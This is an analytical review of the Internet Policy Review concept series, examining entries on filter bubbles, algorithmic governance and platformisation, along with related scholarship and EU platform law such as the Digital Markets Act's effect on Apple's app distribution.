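# Defining Concepts of the Digital Society: the concept series of the journal Internet Policy Review

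## How the series began and what it has published

"Defining concepts of the digital society" is a series of short academic articles, each about one term that people use to describe life with digital technology, such as *datafication*, *filter bubble* or *digital sovereignty*. The articles have appeared since November 2019 in Internet Policy Review, an open-access, peer-reviewed journal on internet regulation. Two German institutes, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin and the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, publish the journal with university and research partners in Britain, France, Spain and Estonia. The journal treats "Concepts" as a separate type of peer-reviewed article, alongside research articles and editorials.

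Christian Katzenbach and Thomas Christian Bächle edit this concept series. When they launched it, both worked in a HIIG research programme that Katzenbach headed for a time. According to the project's web page, HIIG's *Defining concepts of the digital society*, the work began in January 2019 and is self-funded. HIIG started in 2011 with money from Google, which renewed its funding in 2014, according to the institute's magazine, HIIG's *encore 2014* (2014). This funding matters because several entries in the series deal with Google and similar firms, though it does not seem to have made the entries less critical. The entry on datafication, for example, names Google among the companies responsible for most of it.

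Two words recur throughout the series. *Governance* means coordinating and steering social life by rules, whoever makes them. A parliament governs, and so does a company that decides which posts its users may publish. *Datafication* means turning human activity into digital data that someone can analyse and sell. When a person orders a taxi through an app instead of hailing one on the street, the company gets a record of the time, route and price, which it can use to predict the next trip or to sell advertising.

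### The argument of the 2019 editorial

Katzenbach and Bächle (2019) begin *Defining concepts of the digital society* with their own research on artificial intelligence and robots. They had noticed that people credit machine-learning systems with intentions, free will or even consciousness. These ideas do not match what the systems can do, but they influence what developers aim for and how politicians talk about regulation. The editors argue that scholarly terms such as "algorithmic governance" or "smart technologies" can have similar effects. Any such term highlights some features of a situation and obscures others, carries value judgements, and may suggest a particular kind of regulation. The more people use the term, the more self-evident both the thing it names and its framing seem.

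They also complain that researchers, companies and policymakers have got used to branding new terms, many of which are merely catchy. They think somebody should ask which of these terms are worth having, which help analysis and which describe anything new.

The editors still see a use for big words. They argue that empirical studies usually look at one small part of a change, and that the results accumulate without being connected. A good concept can connect them because it works as a middle-range theory, the sociologist Robert Merton's name for a theory that covers more than a single finding but much less than society as a whole. For instance, research on police software that predicts burglaries and research on software that deletes posts belong to different fields with different journals. The concept of "algorithmic governance" covers both, so researchers in one field can see questions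 about bias or accountability that came up in the other.

The complaint and the defence are in some tension, because a term joins findings from many fields by being broad, and breadth is also a good part of what makes a term catchy. The editorial offers no test for telling useful breadth from empty breadth and leaves that judgement to each entry's authors, who were not always disinterested. Katzenbach co-wrote the entry on algorithmic governance himself, and the datafication entry presents its authors' own theory.

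Under the series format, each entry should explain where its term comes from, the academic traditions behind it, how different kinds of research use it now, its social, political, cultural, ethical or economic relevance, and what it adds to analysis. Entries should be short and readable enough for students, officials and journalists. The editors also favoured co-authors from different disciplines.

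The editors are frank about the series' limits. They write that by picking some terms and some authors, the series takes part in the politics of words that it wants to examine. They add that a critic could easily object to its mostly Western outlook, its uneven mix of disciplines, and the imbalance in its authors' gender, race and ethnicity. The first collection supports the point about a Western outlook, since all of its authors worked at institutions in Europe, North America or Australia. The circle of people involved was also fairly small. For example, Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay and Jeanette Hofmann, whom the editors thank for advice on the project, each co-wrote a later entry.

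### The first five entries

The collection opened with entries on algorithmic governance, datafication, the filter bubble, platformisation and privacy. None of these terms was new, and the editors call platformisation and datafication household terms, so at least at first, the series reviewed vocabulary that researchers already shared. The entry on algorithmic governance covers the ordering of social life through software, and the entry on platformisation covers the spread of digital platforms into one sector after another.

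In *Datafication*, Mejias and Couldry (2019) trace the term to a 2013 book on big data by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier. They describe two processes that go together: converting human life into numbers and drawing value, very often profit, from the result. They argue that this is a new form of colonialism, "data colonialism", in which companies appropriate social life as empires once appropriated land and labour. They close by asking how to halt the companies' expansion, so the entry is advocacy as well as reference.

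Matzner and Ochs (2019), in *Privacy*, decline to give a clear-cut definition and instead explain why the older ones no longer fit. Most theories of privacy, like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, focus on a person's control over data about them, but much of the data that makes companies powerful consists of patterns across many people, which show what someone is like without identifying them. They therefore want theories of privacy to take in groups, social relations and the setting in which information arises. However, Helen Nissenbaum, whose idea of privacy as a fit between information and its social context the entry discusses at length, held in 2019 that no development had been disruptive for privacy, despite datafication.

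The entry on the filter bubble differs from the others in the series because its author wants people to stop using the term. The American activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser popularised it in a 2011 book, which opens with two friends who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got investment information and the other got news. Pariser concluded that personalising algorithms shut each user into a separate world of information. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, first objects that Pariser never defined the term. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the related term "echo chamber" in 2001 and did not define it either. Researchers have therefore had to supply their own definitions, so a study that finds filter bubbles may be measuring something quite different from a study that finds none.

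Bruns then goes through the evidence. For search engines it is fairly one-sided. Three studies of 2018, one in the United States and two in Germany, found that people with different political and other interests saw largely the same results. For social media the findings conflict, and Bruns relies on several kinds of research:

- An analysis for the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* before the German election of 2017 found that the Facebook followers of most parties kept meeting on pages about news, entertainment and sport. Followers of the far-right AfD were the exception.
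- Maps of who follows whom on Twitter in Australia and Norway showed clusters around shared interests, with few real breaks between them.
- In a Pew survey of 2016, only 23% of American Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs.
- A long-term study of the United States found that polarisation between 1996 and 2016 grew more among the groups least likely to use the internet than among those most likely to.

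Bruns adds that even readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the *New York Times* or similar outlets. They knew what the other side was saying and rejected it. For Bruns, the filter that matters is therefore in people's heads, and the main question is why different groups interpret the same information so differently. Bruns regards the talk of filter bubbles as a moral panic that suits established media and politicians, because they can blame technology for the loss of their audience instead of examining their own failings. Bruns suggests letting both terms "fade into obscurity", but also asks scholars to keep contradicting them for as long as politicians and journalists use them.

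Bruns's case is strong on search and weaker on social media. To make the term testable, Bruns defines a filter bubble as a group whose members choose to communicate with one another and exclude outsiders. This definition leaves out Pariser's algorithm, so evidence against such groups is not quite evidence against Pariser's claim. Bruns separately argues that Facebook's algorithm could hardly favour a user's political allies if the user's network is mixed and mostly unpolitical. But a ranking system could learn from what users click on, regardless of who their friends are. The definition also requires members both to seek out like-minded people and to avoid everyone else, so it would not cover a mild but widespread narrowing of what people see.

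The series has not published a reply. Bruns made the same argument in a book, *Are Filter Bubbles Real?*, also published in 2019. Ignas Kalpokas, who reviewed it for the London School of Economics, welcomed it as a counterweight to an often uncritical belief in filter bubbles but placed the truth "somewhere in the middle".

### The entries since 2020

HIIG's list of the series, *Defining concepts of the digital society* (2019), contains sixteen entries, eleven of them published after the first collection. The institute last updated the list on 15 August 2023.

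Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, came first, with a discussion of what it would take to open up otherwise opaque systems. Five more entries followed in December 2020:

- Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder (2020), in *Digital commons*, present information and culture that people create and maintain together online as a way beyond surveillance capitalism.
- Hildebrandt (2020), in *Smart technologies*, sorts "smart" systems into three levels by how far they can respond to their surroundings without human help.
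- Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, connect bias in software with efforts to build human values into design, and insist that society must also remedy the origins of the bias.
- Michael Veale and Ian Brown, in *Cybersecurity*, ask how that term lost touch with the social sciences.
- Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel, in *Digital sovereignty*, examine the claim that a state, an economy or an individual should be able to decide for itself in digital matters.

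Publication then slowed. In 2021 Balázs Bodó, Jaya Klara Brekke and Jaap-Henk Hoepman wrote on decentralisation, both as a design for computer networks and as a political idea. Sebastian Berg and Jeanette Hofmann wrote on digital democracy the same year, by which they mean the relation between collective self-government and the digital infrastructures it operates through. Three entries date from 2022. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, ask what justice requires when datafication raises problems that digital rights do not cover. White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, discuss machines that recognise or perform emotions and the cultural assumptions that engineers build into them. David Lyon wrote on surveillance, updating a term that is several centuries old. The institute's list includes no entries from the first half of 2023,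 though the journal still offered "Concepts" as an article category in 2025.

In 2019 the editors announced five concepts for the following year: digital commons, transparency, autonomous systems, value in design and smart technologies. They published four on time, but two had changed. "Transparency" was narrowed to transparency in artificial intelligence, and "value in design" became the entry that HIIG lists simply as "Algorithmic bias", a better-known phrase. This last change suggests that the editors were following the debate at least as much as leading it.

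The absence of "autonomous systems" from the list is conspicuous because the editorial had named the term among the best candidates for the series and the project page mentions it in its first sentence. Hildebrandt covers some of the same ground in discussing how the agency of machines differs from that of people, but approaches it through the concept of "smartness".

The editors also invited counter-positions and said that commentaries on published entries would follow at regular intervals. However, each of the sixteen items on the institute's list covers its own term, and none is a commentary on an earlier entry. *Data justice* comes closest, since it takes up datafication and moves the discussion from harm to remedy, but it extends that discussion rather than rebutting it. In practice, then, the series has one authoritative treatment of each term. This makes it convenient as a reference,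 but less of a platform for contesting concepts than the editorial described.

### The journal's separate glossary

The concept series consists of critical essays, one of which, on privacy, deliberately leaves its term undefined. People sometimes think of the series as a glossary, but that name is loose. It is also confusing, because the journal has a separate glossary project.

*Introducing the glossary of decentralised technosocial systems* (Ferrari, 2021) opened the journal's *Glossary* section in April 2021. A blockchain research group at the University of Amsterdam started the glossary with teams in Madrid, Berlin and Paris, and none of its five editors is involved in editing the concept series. Its subject is much narrower than that of the concept series, covering technologies that work without a central operator, such as blockchains and peer-to-peer networks. Entries include "mining",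 "cypherpunk", "self-sovereign identity" and "cryptocurrency", with additions as late as April 2024. They usually begin with a definition.

The glossary also takes contributions differently. Its *Call for contribution* asked for abstracts of at most 200 words, to be developed into short entries, and was open to people from outside universities. Reviewers and ordinary readers comment on the drafts in public before the editors decide. The Institute of Network Cultures has also published the entries as a book, *Log Out*.

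The reasons behind the two projects are nearly opposite. Katzenbach and Bächle worried about words that everyone uses but few people examine, while Ferrari worries about words that hardly anyone outside a small scene knows. In Ferrari's account, terms from the large technology companies spread by themselves, but terms from the resistant edges of the internet stay obscure, along with the alternatives they describe. The glossary is thus openly an attempt to bring words into wider use, whereas the concept series mostly examines words already in wide use.

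The glossary and the concept series overlap on one topic, decentralisation, for which Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman wrote an entry in each. The glossary entry, from May 2021, covers only what decentralisation means for blockchains and similar ledgers, while the concept series entry treats the idea more generally.

### Citation counts

Citations are the obvious measure of whether other researchers noticed the entries, but the counts depend heavily on the index. In September 2025, RePEc, an economics index, listed 12 citations for *Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019). That is very few for one of the best-known entries, but RePEc mostly does not cover the journals of the media scholars, lawyers and sociologists who are most likely to cite it. Hong Kong Baptist University's research page for *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* gives 36 citations in Scopus,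 an index that spans the disciplines. Because the two indexes differ in coverage, these counts do not show that the entry on bias has had three times the influence. A fair ranking of the sixteen entries would need counts taken from one broad index on the same day, with some allowance for the first entries having had about three years longer to collect citations than the last.

Even that would show only how often authors referred to an entry, not why. Someone who cites the datafication entry may have learned the word there, or may have used it for years and wanted a reference for a definition. Some scholars who cite Bruns's entry may have stopped using "filter bubble", while others may mention the criticism and keep using the term. To find out whether an entry changed anyone's vocabulary, one has to compare how people used the word before and after the entry appeared.

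## Algorithmic governance: the 2019 entry and its rivals

The phrase "algorithmic governance" appeared in Internet Policy Review six years before the concept series began. Musiani (2013) used it in two section headings of *Governance by algorithms*, one on web search and one on recommendations in online shops. The article partly reported on a May 2013 conference at New York University, whose organisers had deliberately chosen the ambiguous name "Governing Algorithms". The name could refer to the rules governments make for algorithms or to the power algorithms have over people, and the conference dealt with both.

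### Earlier names for the idea

Musiani's first example was Google's ranking of search results. The algorithm weighed how many other pages cited a page, how many people visited it, who recommended it and how quickly its topic was spreading. Google kept part of the formula secret. Few people look far down a list of results, so the ranking affects which political and social questions the public regards as important. The second example was Amazon's recommendation software, which matched each item a customer had bought with similar items and combined the matches into a list of suggestions. Musiani counted both as governance because the software arranged what people saw and so influenced what they did next, even though neither company ordered anyone to do anything.

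In *Governance by Algorithms*, Just and Latzer (2016) developed this into a theory. They surveyed internet services that automatically select content for users, and argued that such selection was a growing source of social order. Like newspapers and television, automatic selection shapes people's behaviour and their picture of the world, but that picture is more personal to each user. They described algorithms as institutions, among other things. In the social sciences, an institution is any lasting arrangement that makes some actions easy and others difficult, such as a law, a market or a custom.

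*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) credits the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly with coining a competing term, "algorithmic regulation". O'Reilly recommended that governments decide on an outcome, measure in real time whether they are achieving it, and adjust the rules accordingly. Engineers call this feedback control, and a thermostat works the same way.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017), in *Algorithmic regulation*, adopted O'Reilly's phrase and examined it critically. Yeung's definition in essence describes a loop. Somebody sets a goal in advance, either to manage a risk or to change behaviour. A system continuously collects data from the many parts of what it regulates, computes from the data how things are going, and then adjusts its own operation or prompts someone to adjust it. A motorway with variable speed limits is one example. The goal is safe and steady traffic, sensors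 count the cars, and software lowers the limit when the road fills up. Cameras then catch drivers who ignore the new limit.

By 2017, then, researchers had two overlapping vocabularies for much the same subject, and the entry arrived in the middle of an existing discussion.

### The entry's definition

Christian Katzenbach, who also edits the series, and Lena Ulbricht, who worked at the Berlin Social Science Center, published their entry on 29 November 2019. They define algorithmic governance as a form of social ordering that relies on coordination between actors, follows rules and involves "particularly complex computer-based epistemic procedures". *Algorithms, contexts, governance* (Gritsenko, Markham and colleagues, 2022) quotes this definition in full. Social ordering is anything that makes people's behaviour more regular, as laws, prices and queues do. An epistemic procedure is a way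 of producing knowledge, such as calculating from old crime reports which streets burglars will probably visit next.

The definition does not require a goal or a government, so it can cover a welfare office, an employer and a social network. Its weak point is the word "complex". A housing office might rank applicants with a simple points formula. The formula would decide who gets a flat, and applicants could object to it for the same reasons they object to machine learning, yet it is hardly complex. If complexity matters because it makes a decision hard to understand or contest, putting that in the definition would be clearer.

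"Coordination between actors" is also an odd description of some of the cases. It suggests that the people involved have some say, but a driver or a benefit claimant usually has to accept whatever the software does.

Katzenbach and Ulbricht use the concept to bring together research on the public sector, the management of workers and online communication. They argue that all three fields have the same disputes over datafication and surveillance, bias, transparency, and how much people can still decide for themselves. The entry also lists "politicisation" as a keyword, which points to a related worry. If officials build a contested choice into software, such as whom to inspect for fraud, people can mistake it for a technical matter that needs no public debate.

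The recurring disputes support the editors' argument that a broad term can connect separate fields, but similar complaints sometimes need different remedies. A driver suspended by an app may be able to switch to another company, while a benefit claimant cannot switch to another welfare state. Public authorities also have legal duties that companies lack. Researchers still have to study each field on its own to find such differences.

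### Predictive policing and content moderation

One of the entry's two short case studies is on predictive policing, in which software typically uses records of past crimes to estimate where more are likely and marks those places for patrols. Officers generally remain responsible for the decisions, and the rules often require a human to review the software's output. Even so, the forecast influences where officers go, and this can distort the data. If extra patrols in one district lead police to record more minor offences there, the software may mark that district again, even if it has no more crime than others.

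The other case is automated content moderation, the use of software to find and remove posts that break a platform's rules. A platform can compare each upload with a database of forbidden files, or train a program to estimate whether a new post breaks a rule. Either way, it can block a post before any employee sees it. The operator is usually a company enforcing its own rules, and the user may learn only that the post is gone.

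Both practices sort things with calculations that outsiders can rarely check, but they differ in who is in charge, how much the software does by itself and what happens to the people affected. Katzenbach and Ulbricht conclude from these cases that algorithmic governance is "multiple, contingent and contested". It takes different forms in different settings and jurisdictions, and interests, power and resistance shape it.

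The conclusion is sensible, and it matters for method. *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (2020) distinguishes studies of single algorithms, which may involve reverse engineering the code, from studies of the social and technical setting in which the algorithms run. If the setting matters as much as Katzenbach and Ulbricht think, studies of code can explain only part of what happens. But the conclusion is not specific to algorithms, since one could also call tax collection or road building multiple, contingent and contested. It is mainly useful for answering people who think that software has the same effects everywhere, and it does not predict what the effects will be in a given place.

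Gritsenko and Wood (2020), in an article also called *Algorithmic governance*, use speeding, disinformation and social sharing to illustrate governance from above by the state, self-governance and joint governance. They argue that algorithms made governing more efficient in these cases but left the people who govern less room for discretion. For instance, a police officer can let a speeding driver off with a warning, but that option disappears when a camera triggers the fine automatically. Power moves to those who decide, at the design stage, which options the system will offer.

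Further cases could refute this claim, though three chosen illustrations are not much support for a general rule. Gritsenko and Wood also use the term "algorithmic governance" more narrowly than Katzenbach and Ulbricht do. They mean a particular way of governing, through design, whereas Katzenbach and Ulbricht include many different ways.

### Governance or regulation? The example of Uber

The choice between "governance" and "regulation" may look like a quarrel over labels, and to some extent it is. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, write that there is no clear-cut difference between the two terms and that the choice often reflects an author's discipline. They themselves treat regulation as a part of governance, namely the part in which somebody pursues a goal set in advance. On this view, regulation has three functions:

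- setting a standard;
- gathering information on whether people meet it;
- intervening when they do not.

Florian Eyert, Florian Irgmaier and Ulbricht turned these functions into a scheme for comparing cases and applied it to Uber's management of its drivers. Uber publicly emphasises its drivers' independence, while the scheme focuses on what the app expects of them, how the company measures their compliance, and what happens to those who do not comply. According to Ulbricht and Yeung's summary of the results, drivers find it almost impossible to break the rules. The app measures their compliance closely, influences their behaviour and leaves them under constant threat of exclusion from the platform. They have little room for professional judgement or everyday resistance, which also makes it harder for them to trust the company or organise.

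The concept of regulation works well here because it identifies an actor with a goal and the means to achieve it, which makes it easier to say who should answer for the result. The entry's phrase "coordination between actors" would somewhat understate Uber's power over a driver whom it can remove from its platform.

Krishnan Vasudevan and Ngai Keung Chan reached a different result by interviewing and observing Uber drivers. They found, as Gritsenko and colleagues report, that the app makes work resemble a game and sets drivers against one another through automated feedback, often with no way to appeal. But they also found drivers who tricked the system and kept some control over their work. A study of the app's design could easily miss these tricks. The two studies may be compatible, because a driver can outwit the app in small ways without being able to change the terms of the job.

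Ulbricht and Yeung write that the concept of algorithmic regulation starts from the perspective of the people who design and develop a system, not its users. The concept of governance has no such starting point, so it can include drivers' tricks, passengers' ratings, court rulings and city licensing rules, all of which can affect how an Uber driver works.

The choice of term explains only part of the difference, however. It influences where researchers look first, but the methods they choose probably matter more. Vasudevan and Chan talked to drivers, and a researcher who prefers "regulation" could do the same. The collection of articles that Ulbricht and Yeung introduce includes a study of users by Noemi Festic, who found that people do not follow algorithmic recommendations blindly.

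The need for a goal set in advance is a more serious problem in other fields. Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede studied security programmes that search airline passenger records and data on international bank transfers for suspects. What counts as "security" in these programmes is uncertain and changes over time. The software also flags people for closer inspection by an official, which is more than a recommendation but not quite a punishment, though a person stopped at the airport may experience it as one. Fleur Johns and Caroline Compton studied two United Nations tools that map haze and cyclones but produce no recommendations or decisions. Ulbricht and Yeung accept that such maps may fit better under "algorithmic surveillance".

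The entry's definition can cover the security programmes because it requires no fixed goal. The maps are harder to classify because it is not obvious whose behaviour they order or by what rule, though they involve complex calculation and many choices about what users will see. So "governance" is the better word when purposes are vague or many parties are involved, and "regulation" is better when one party has set a target and can enforce it. In Uber's case, I think "regulation" fits the company's side of the relationship and "governance" fits the rest.

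### How researchers and lawmakers use the term

Two years after the entry appeared, the vocabulary was still unsettled, and its co-author Ulbricht published a collection with Yeung under a different term, "algorithmic regulation". The two had met at a research retreat in October 2017 and discovered a shared interest in the subject. They explain that they avoid "algorithmic governance" because readers might take it to mean something different. They also wanted to stay faithful to Yeung's 2017 article, and they thought "governance" too soft. The word became popular as governments handed services to private firms and confined themselves to "steering" while others did the "rowing". In their view, software often does the rowing, since it carries out rules that one side has imposed.

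They refer to the entry as a literature review that shows how many kinds of research deal with the subject. This use is reasonable but does not depend on the entry's definition. Katzenbach's later titles vary too. The HIIG publication list includes a 2020 article he wrote with Robert Gorwa and Reuben Binns on algorithmic content moderation, one of the entry's two cases. Its subtitle contains the term "platform governance".

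Gritsenko and colleagues rely on the entry more heavily. They quote its definition in introducing a collection of eight articles, and call algorithmic governance arguably the broadest concept for the power of algorithms, compared with narrower ones such as "algorithmic regulation" and "algorithmic management". But in the next sentence they apply the term whenever algorithmic systems intervene in social ordering, dropping the definition's conditions about coordination, rules and complexity. The definition therefore serves mostly as a reference for a word they already wanted to use.

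New names also continue to appear. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) has "digital statecraft" in its subtitle and cites works on "algorithmic government" and "algorithmic decision-making". One paper is weak evidence about a whole field, but it shows that authors writing on this subject in 2026 could still choose a main term other than "algorithmic governance".

When the European Commission proposed its rules on artificial intelligence in 2021, Ulbricht and Yeung saw a clear break with 2016, when many people considered voluntary self-regulation by the industry sufficient. The debate had moved to regulation *of* algorithms, the other meaning in the ambiguity that the New York conference had played on. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 applies to "AI systems", which it defines by how they work and what they produce, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It does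 not define algorithmic governance, and it uses "governance" in more ordinary administrative senses, such as the handling of training data and the division of work among supervisory authorities. This is understandable, because companies have to be able to tell whether the law covers their products, and a definition such as "a form of social ordering" would give them little guidance.

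## Platformisation: from a software term to a description of society

"Platformisation" has a clearer starting point than "algorithmic governance". In *The Platformization of the Web*, the media scholar Anne Helmond (2015) used the term to describe a change in how websites and social media exchange data. Helmond asked how Facebook had turned from a social network site, where people keep profiles and lists of friends, into a platform on which outsiders can build software.

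The change has two sides. First, the platform's features spread to the rest of the web. When a newspaper puts Facebook's Like button under its articles, each click sends data back to Facebook. Second, outside sites prepare their data for the platform to use, which Helmond called making data "platform ready". To attract readers, the same newspaper might label the headline and picture of each article so that Facebook displays them properly when someone shares the link.

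In this first sense, platformisation meant a change in websites. Helmond developed the idea further in a dissertation, *The web as platform*. José van Dijck, who later co-wrote the entry on platformisation, was on the committee that examined the dissertation.

### The 2019 definitions

Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck (2019) begin *Platformisation* by discussing the word "platform". Internet companies and business journalists had liked the word because it sounds open and sturdy, and because it drew attention away from how the companies made money. They define platforms as programmable digital infrastructures that enable and shape personalised interactions between end-users and "complementors", the outside people and businesses that supply something through the platform, such as app developers, advertisers or Uber drivers. Platforms do this by systematically collecting data, processing them with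 algorithms, earning money from them and passing them on.

The entry defines platformisation as the "penetration of the infrastructures, economic processes, and governmental frameworks of platforms" into other parts of the economy and of life, and the reorganisation of "cultural practices and imaginations" around platforms. "Governmental" here refers to the rules that companies make for their users, not to states. Helmond had earlier written about platform extensions penetrating the web, whereas the entry describes markets and rules penetrating journalism, transport, education, finance and health care.

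The authors put this definition together from four research traditions:

- Software studies scholars, Helmond among them, examine the technical connections. These include application programming interfaces, through which one company's software requests data from another's, and software development kits, which are packages of ready-made code that developers build into their apps. Jean-Christophe Plantin and colleagues compared the largest platforms in 2018 with the old railway, telephone and electricity monopolies.
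- Business scholars explain how platforms grow and keep competitors out.
- Critical political economists ask who pays for that growth. They write about exploited workers, surveillance and what Dal Yong Jin calls "platform imperialism", the continuation of American imperialism through companies such as Facebook and Google.
- Cultural studies scholars look at what people do on platforms and how they think about it. Brooke Erin Duffy, for example, argues that new occupations such as blogging and vlogging tend to reproduce old hierarchies that leave women's work underpaid or unrecognised.

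The rest of the entry relies on two ideas from the business scholars. A *two-sided market* is one in which a company brings together two groups that want something from each other. A games console connects players with game publishers, and a newspaper connects readers with advertisers. If the console's maker also lets advertisers reach the players, the market has three sides. *Network effects* are the benefits that people get from other people joining. Direct effects come from people on the same side of the market, as when a messaging app becomes more useful because more friends are on it. Indirect effects come from the other side. More games attract more players, who in turn attract more publishers. Both kinds help a large platform grow and make it hard for a newcomer to catch up.

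Poell and colleagues admit that most political economists and cultural studies scholars do not use the word "platformisation". It was familiar mainly in software studies, although the series editors thought it a household term. The entry offered the other fields a new label for work they were already doing.

### App stores as the worked example

"Platformisation" divides the institutional side of the process into three dimensions (data infrastructures, markets and governance) and illustrates each with the app stores of Apple and Google.

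The first dimension is about who controls the technical systems through which data pass. People can download programs for a desktop computer from many places, but in 2019 Apple allowed outside software on the iPhone only through its App Store. Apple could therefore decide which apps people got and, indirectly, which data those apps collected. It also set standards for the data. Its HealthKit software stores health and fitness data centrally on Apple devices, and a developer who uses it in a running app accepts Apple's view of what counts as health data. But Poell and colleagues point out that Apple's categories have influence only because many developers choose to use HealthKit.

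As markets, the app stores connect developers with users on terms that Apple and Google set. Developers can enter fairly easily, so there are millions of apps, but in 2017 users tended to stick to about 40 each. A new developer therefore depends heavily on advertising and on whether Apple or Google promotes the app. The competition also pushes developers to record what users do, to keep them and earn more from them, which helps explain the datafication in the first dimension.

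Platform companies govern through interfaces, algorithms and contracts. They decide which buttons people can press, which apps appear near the top of a list and what the terms of service forbid. Google often changes the ranking in its Play Store to find the most profitable order, and developers cannot see how the ranking works. An app could lose downloads without its developer having changed anything or knowing why. Apple has a history of removing apps unexpectedly. "Platformisation" calls for researchers to study all these instruments together, because secret algorithms get most of the attention but are only one means of control.

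Cultural practices, the fourth element, get much less space in the example. They appear mainly as users' habit of sticking to a few apps and developers' adoption of tools such as HealthKit. "Imaginations" hardly come up. One could ask, for instance, whether people have started to think of health as a daily step count because their phones count steps. The authors do say that further work on the link between institutional and cultural change is especially important.

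### Apple's control since the Digital Markets Act

The App Store is no longer the only permitted source of iPhone apps in the European Union. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 places special duties on "gatekeepers", which are very large companies whose services other businesses need to reach customers. The European Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper in September 2023. From March 2024, Apple allowed other ways of distributing iPhone apps in the 27 EU countries (Apple, 2024). It also challenged the designation in court, but lost in July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

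A long dispute over the terms followed. In April 2025 the Commission decided that Apple was breaking the law by restricting how developers could direct customers to offers elsewhere, and reached preliminary findings against it on app distribution, 9to5Mac reports. After talks with the Commission, Apple (2026) announced new terms, which have applied since 1 October.

Under these terms, set out in Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, people can install apps from rival app shops or directly from a developer's website. But each shop, and each developer who distributes apps from a website, needs Apple's authorisation. Apple also checks every app for security, privacy and basic functioning, which it calls notarisation, and takes a 5% commission on digital sales. If someone spends €10 in a game from a rival shop, Apple gets 50 cents, leaving tax aside. In the App Store, with Apple's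 payment system, it would get €2.60, or €1.50 if the developer is in its small business programme. Developers who sell elsewhere have to report their sales to Apple.

Of the entry's three dimensions, the market has changed most, since Apple now has competitors in distributing iPhone apps. Apple's role in governance has shrunk but remains considerable. It notarises apps sold in rival shops, which is a lighter review than the one for the App Store, where it also enforces rules on content and commerce. The infrastructure is still Apple's. Apps from rival shops run on the same operating system, and HealthKit defines health data the same way for them.

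The Commission welcomed the new terms. Epic Games, which has long opposed Apple's fees and has a commercial interest in lowering them, said the terms "deliberately violate" the DMA, according to 150sec. *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, objects more generally that the Commission negotiated with Apple behind closed doors and that, without a formal decision, other companies have nothing to challenge in court. It also puts the previous charge for some App Store sales at roughly 20%, so the new rate of 26% would be an increase. The objection about procedure fits the entry's analysis rather well, because the developers who depend on Apple's rules had no formal part in negotiating the new ones.

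### The words of the law

EU lawmakers regulate platforms but have not defined platformisation. The main terms in the *Digital Markets Act* (2022) are "gatekeeper" and "core platform service". Core platform services connect businesses with users or are services that both groups rely on. They include app stores, which the law treats as a kind of "online intermediation" for software (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)842*).

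The Digital Services Act (DSA), also from 2022, deals mainly with illegal content and other risks online. Its key term is "online platform", which roughly means a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. According to Eduverse's guide to the law, *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, a system for sharing material only within one school usually falls outside this definition. Researchers who study platformisation might treat the same system as a central case if teachers and pupils have come to organise their work around software that a large company controls.

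The lawmakers had a practical reason to prefer "platform". The Commission can fine the owner of a service, but nobody owns a process.

Academic vocabulary did reach the DMA by another route. *Introduction to the special issue on Locating and theorising platform power* (Nieborg, Poell and colleagues, 2024) noted that the DMA contains notions such as "multisidedness" and "multi-homing", the use of several competing platforms at once. Both come from economics and management. Of the entry's four traditions, business scholarship therefore had the most visible influence on the law's wording, through its scholars' own work. Nieborg and colleagues regard the two laws as essential but too narrow, because the DMA is about markets, both laws concentrate on companies that are already very powerful, and neither reaches far beyond the EU.

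### What the term leaves out

Platformisation covers software, markets, rules, habits and imaginations in every sphere of life, but the definition of "platform" still excludes some things. A shoe shop that sells its own stock on its own website has gone online, but it has not become a platform, because no outside suppliers deal with customers through it. A printed newspaper is a two-sided market, but it is not a platform because nobody can program it. Moving a hospital's paper files into its own closed database is digitisation but not platformisation.

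It is much harder to say how far platformisation has gone in a given case. The entry gives no threshold or measure, so two researchers could apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether a whole sector has been platformised. For example, they could disagree about whether a bakery taking orders through Instagram means that Instagram has penetrated the baking trade.

It is also unclear whether both halves of the definition have to apply. Suppose a hospital moves its records to a platform company's cloud service, but doctors and patients don't change anything they do. Only the first half would apply. "Platformisation" treats the halves as two views of one process, which probably implies that habits would change sooner or later. That may be right, but it is an empirical question that a definition should not settle in advance.

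Poell and colleagues defend the breadth of the term by arguing that the parts of platformisation cause one another. Crowded app stores lead developers to collect more data, so someone who studied only data collection would miss one of the reasons for it. They also argue that public institutions must understand how the parts work together to regulate platformisation effectively and democratically. This is a good argument for studying the parts together, but it does not show that a single word has to name them all.

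"Platformisation" describes a process that mostly American companies drive, and acknowledges that it cannot do justice to the variations elsewhere. The main exception it mentions is China, where Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent grew with strong state support and oversight. The paper also describes itself as only the outline of a research programme.

Many business scholars use a stricter definition. Those whom Nieborg and colleagues call "platform purists" count a company as a platform only if it runs a multi-sided market. This definition makes studies easier to compare, and Nieborg and colleagues say their own work has benefited greatly from it. But the purists focus on what happens inside a platform's own markets, which leaves out much of what interests the other three traditions, such as how a company lobbies governments or how its users come to see their work.

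### Platform power and artificial intelligence

Rafael Grohmann's Portuguese translation made the entry available to readers outside the English-language debate, which is useful because the entry focuses, as its three authors acknowledge, on American companies. They later moved on to a related term, "platform power", and edited a 2024 special issue of Internet Policy Review on it with Robyn Caplan of Duke University.

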